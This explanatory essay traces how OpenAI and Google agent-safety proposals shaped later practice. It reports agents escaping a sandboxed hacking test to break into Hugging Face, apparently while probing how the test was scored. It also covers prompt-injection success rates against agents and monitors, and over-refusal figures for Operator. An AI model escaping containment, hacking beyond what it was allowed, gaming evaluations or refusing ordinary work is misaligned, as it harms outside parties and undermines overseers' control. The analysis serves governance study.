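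OpenAI decided that approval wasn't enough for some tasks, so it trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions. Operator refused 94% of them in a test on artificial examples. ChatGPT agent was less reliable on a similar OpenAI test, which covered tasks such as transferring money between accounts. It refused 89%, compared with 98% for the newer version of Operator. Strictness can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On a standard test for this problem, Operator passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

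OpenAI added a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This goes a little further than the 2023 paper, which suggested periodic time-outs for agents that had run too long. It also partly addresses careless approval, because the user has to stay with the task. However, software can detect an open page and a moving mouse more easily than it can detect attention.

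### Monitors, records and the stop button

The main risk of automatic monitoring identified in the 2023 paper was that hidden instructions could mislead both the agent and its monitor. Operator needed a monitor because, even after OpenAI had trained it to resist malicious instructions, it still followed them in 23% of 31 test scenarios, compared with 62% without any protection. The scenarios were harder than ordinary browsing because they had succeeded against earlier versions of the model. OpenAI manually reviewed the remaining failures and found only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

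The monitor at first detected 79% of 77 attacks that testers had devised. It detected 99% after an update, which OpenAI completed in a day after testers found new attacks. Fast updates are an advantage, but 79% is the better guide to how the monitor might do against an attack nobody at OpenAI has seen yet. The monitor also raised false alarms on about one in 300 harmless screens (46 of 13,704). If false alarms were independent, a task that took 100 screens would have about a 29% chance of at least one needless pause. That is tolerable for someone booking a holiday but irritating for anyone who uses the agent all day, which gives OpenAI some reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

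With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied more on limiting the damage. It restricted the agent's ability to send data from the terminal and switched off ChatGPT's memory, so that an attacker couldn't extract what the system remembered about a user. Both restrictions applied "at launch", and OpenAI wrote that it might revisit them. The precautions were sensible, since in one test the agent resisted only 67% of the attacks that required it to fetch private information, while the newer version of Operator resisted 75%. The test covered the model alone, without the monitors and other protections around it.

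OpenAI's clearest decision against something its paper had left open was on legibility. Shavit and colleagues asked whether deployers should have to show users an agent's "internal monologue". Under the Model Spec of October 2025, some models produce hidden reasoning that users and developers see only in summary, if at all. OpenAI says it hides the reasoning because it may include content that breaks OpenAI's rules, and for "competitive reasons". The AI Agent Index describes ChatGPT agent as having visible reasoning and a full trace of its actions. The visible reasoning might well be a summary, which users can't compare with the original. The trace of actions is more useful because users can compare it with what happened to their calendar or bank account.

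ChatGPT agent uses a public technical standard to sign every request it sends to a website, so a shop can verify that the request came from OpenAI's agent. The 2023 proposal was more ambitious because its identifier would have led to the user. A signature alone doesn't identify the user, so a fraud victim would still have to ask OpenAI who gave the order. For ordinary users this is probably better, because the shop doesn't learn more about them than it needs to.

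OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sets out rules to support the stop button, the simplest of the seven recommendations. An agent and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" covering what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant arranging a user's business trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking anything. Every scope needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until somebody approves a new one. Any agents it hands work to must keep to the same scope and obey the same order to stop. Before doing anything irreversible, the agent should prepare for being shut down halfway, for example by making a backup.

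### From "could" to "must"

These rules are much firmer than the 2023 paper's recommendations. Shavit and colleagues wrote that deployers "can" make agents time out, while the Model Spec's rule is "Every scope must include a shutdown timer". OpenAI had evidently become more confident about what a well-behaved agent does.

But the paper was about what developers, deployers and users might do, while the Model Spec is mostly about how a model should behave. If a model ignores the shutdown timer, the model needs more training, but it isn't clear that OpenAI has broken a promise. OpenAI also writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, which makes the rules a target. They are still more useful to an outsider than the 2023 wording, because anyone can give a public model the London request and see whether it asks about the budget.

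A company can also change its own rules. In October 2025, OpenAI's rules placed the instruction to control side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, at the "root" level, which neither developers nor users could override. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of the rules that moved the instruction to the user level, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Under the earlier version's definitions, users and developers can explicitly override rules at that level.

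There is a good argument for the change when an action affects only the user. Someone who wants to delete ten thousand old files without a backup should be able to, and a rule that nobody can override shouldn't protect people from their own clear instructions. Infobae also reports that the new version has clearer guidance on authorisation and on supporting human oversight. The argument is weaker when the side effects fall on someone else. The 2025 rule told the assistant to prefer actions that were minimally disruptive to non-users as well as users, and a stranger whose inbox fills with an agent's messages has no say in whether a developer overrides the rule. Other rules against harming people may cover the worst cases.

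*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI therefore reorganised the Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. To its credit, OpenAI made his comparison possible by keeping dated versions online and publishing a list of changes.

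### Did the 2023 paper cause any of this?

The Operator system card doesn't include the agents paper in its references. The five it lists are the GPT-4o system card, a research post, the usage policies, an academic test of safeguards and the Preparedness Framework (Beta).

The overlap in names is better evidence. OpenAI thanks Sandhini Agarwal, Lama Ahmad, Alex Beutel and David Robinson for contributing to the card. All four co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Agarwal was one of its three lead authors. The card also thanks Andrea Vallone, who is listed as an author only on the paper's web page. They had spent months thinking about approvals and monitors in 2023, and presumably remembered some of it when they worked on Operator.

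Shavit and colleagues wrote that many of the practices were already "employed in some form". Online shops asked customers to confirm purchases long before AI agents existed. Operator would almost certainly have asked before buying something even if OpenAI had never released the paper, because buying without confirmation would lead to many refund requests.

The less obvious features are therefore better evidence of influence than the confirmations. The rules that an agent should prepare for its own shutdown partway through a task, and that a stop order should reach every agent it has started, are fairly specific, and both are in the paper. But OpenAI compares its scope rules to the principle of least privilege, an old idea in computer security under which a program gets only the access it needs, and two groups of engineers could have arrived at a timer independently. Most likely, the paper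 recorded what some people at OpenAI already thought, and they or colleagues who had talked to them later built some of it. An internal design document citing the paper would settle whether it influenced the design.

### Google's advice and its products

One of the closest matches between the DeepMind report and OpenAI's rules concerns assistants that serve their developer at the user's expense, which the report treats as misaligned. The October 2025 Model Spec forbids models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal. In its example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the right answer is that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as a commitment about the company's intention to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't benefit them.

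The rule is narrower than the DeepMind principle. OpenAI lets an outside company that builds on its models tell the assistant not to mention competitors, as a shop does in the example. Most people expect a shop's assistant to sell the shop's goods. A personal assistant built by the same company would raise the problem again, because its users would expect it to act in their interest.

Google has made its own products more personalised. In August 2025 it let the Gemini app draw on a user's past conversations, with the setting on by default, and added temporary chats that Gemini doesn't use for this. The 2024 report's advice on memory is so loose that almost any design would be consistent with it, including a setting that people can turn off. But most people never change a default, and the report's concern about unearned familiarity applies most to people who don't think about settings.

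OpenAI's rules on this subject became more specific in 2026, when the new Model Spec included a section on using memory and context in proportion to the task. In an example given by Infobae, someone is comparing job offers, and the model may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. A tester could check that in a few minutes. The DeepMind report would have been more useful with a few rules like this.

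Google has done more on manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities for which it tests its most advanced models. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google DeepMind said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. This is the strongest sign that research on the report's subject has influenced a Google policy, though the reference to research was general and did not cite the report. The new category covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. A fitness app that exploits its user's worries about their body would probably fall well below that threshold, but the 2024 report treated such apps as at least as great a concern.

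Google also described protections for the agent in its Chrome browser, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025). A second model checks each planned action against the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions hidden in the page are less likely to reach it. This directly addresses the problem of an agent and its monitor failing together, though Google's report on assistants had much less on monitoring than OpenAI's paper did. Engineers facing the same attacks look for similar solutions, which is another reason to be careful about crediting either report.

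Safeguards for relationships and long-term well-being are harder to find. A confirmation screen protects someone from a wrong purchase, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped seeing friends. The ChatGPT agent card is typical. It describes tests for mistaken purchases, leaked data and harmful requests, which OpenAI can run in a laboratory before release. These tests can't show how months of use affect people, which is the gap the DeepMind report described.

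### What other developers disclose

OpenAI looks relatively open compared with the rest of the industry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents and relies mainly on public information. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card specific to the agent. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers can't use unpublished results to choose between agents.

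The AI Agent Index rates who is in control on a scale of levels and gives ChatGPT agent several. The user can take over the browser, the agent can ask for feedback, and in some cases it carries on if the user doesn't reply. Someone deciding who was at fault for a bad booking would want to know which of these had happened.

The index mostly records whether a safeguard or document exists. It would treat a monitor that catches 99% of attacks much like one that catches 50%, unless the developer published the figures. It is therefore a poor substitute for the baseline proposed in the 2023 paper, which would have to include how well a safeguard works.

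### The 2026 incidents

In 2023 Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents. They thought containment was especially important during development, when nobody yet knows what a system can do. They also asked how to test a sandbox without risking the agent's escape.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts of it, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR concluded that the agents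 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

In other cases later in the year, OpenAI agents reached an Australian government portal without authorisation, and Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies during a test.

The warning proved right, and OpenAI had published it two and a half years before the break-in. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec also covered this situation. It forbids hacking unless someone with the authority to do so has explicitly allowed it, and states that models should act as if their actions have real effects even when they are probably in a test. OpenAI explained that this keeps behaviour consistent between testing and real use. In July the agents had permission to hack inside a test but went outside it. The training meant to make them follow the rule failed, and so did the sandbox meant to contain them if training failed.

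The break-in also shows a limit of the paper's accountability argument. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in this internal test, so it had no customer to blame. It also had good reason to avoid an embarrassing attack on another company, but it still didn't prevent one. Clear responsibility may well have helped afterwards, since OpenAI investigated and paused part of its training, but it couldn't make up for not knowing how to contain the agents.

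Two of the seven practices, monitoring and attribution, are relevant to the delay. With effective monitoring, OpenAI would have noticed hundreds of its agents attacking an outside company before the attack was over. Hugging Face could have traced the agents to OpenAI at once if attribution had been reliable. ChatGPT agent signs its requests, but this is a safeguard for an agent that behaves normally in a finished product, and an agent breaking into a computer doesn't need to identify itself.

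OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, the highest risk level for hacking ability in its framework, and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities. This applied the practice recommended in 2023 of limiting what an agent may do to a whole product. The restriction controls what customers can do with the model, but it helps less against accidents inside the company, where staff have to test the abilities that customers can't use.

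OpenAI revised the Model Spec that October. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that the change followed growing scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI again acknowledged that its current models didn't fully reflect the document, and was exploring new training methods to help them learn its principles.

### Laws and public pledges

Neither report was binding, even on the company that published it, but several laws now impose requirements on companies. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

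European negotiators reached political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, six days before OpenAI released its paper and four months before the DeepMind report, so the reports can't have led to these duties. The duties concern many of the same problems as the reports, but they apply to the model's developer whether or not anyone has agreed on good practice for agents.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban is much more definite than the DeepMind report's list of considerations, but it covers less. An assistant that steers its user to the developer's overpriced storage has arguably manipulated them, but a loss of $72 a year would be hard to count as significant harm.

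New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. California has had a similar law in force since January 2026. Under the New York law, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe that it has happened. This deadline does little while a developer is unaware of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week after the end of the attack to find that its agents were probably responsible. Reporting laws therefore depend on the kind of monitoring that the 2023 paper recommended. They also give developers an incentive to monitor less closely, unless regulators examine how they monitor their systems.

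These laws cover severe harm much better than the everyday problems in the DeepMind report, such as users becoming dependent on an AI companion or an assistant having too much information about its user. It is easier to write a law about a break-in, which either happened or didn't, than about an unhealthy friendship with a machine.

In September 2026 two developers made a promise that could help with both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see things academics have never been able to see from outside, such as how often a monitor fails or how many people use an AI companion for six hours a day.

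These pledges are firmer commitments than most of what the two reports contain, because outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived. But no law requires either company to keep its pledge, and much depends on the terms the evaluators work under. An evaluator who can read every record but needs the company's approval to publish would be in much the same position as the researchers who left OpenAI over its reviews.
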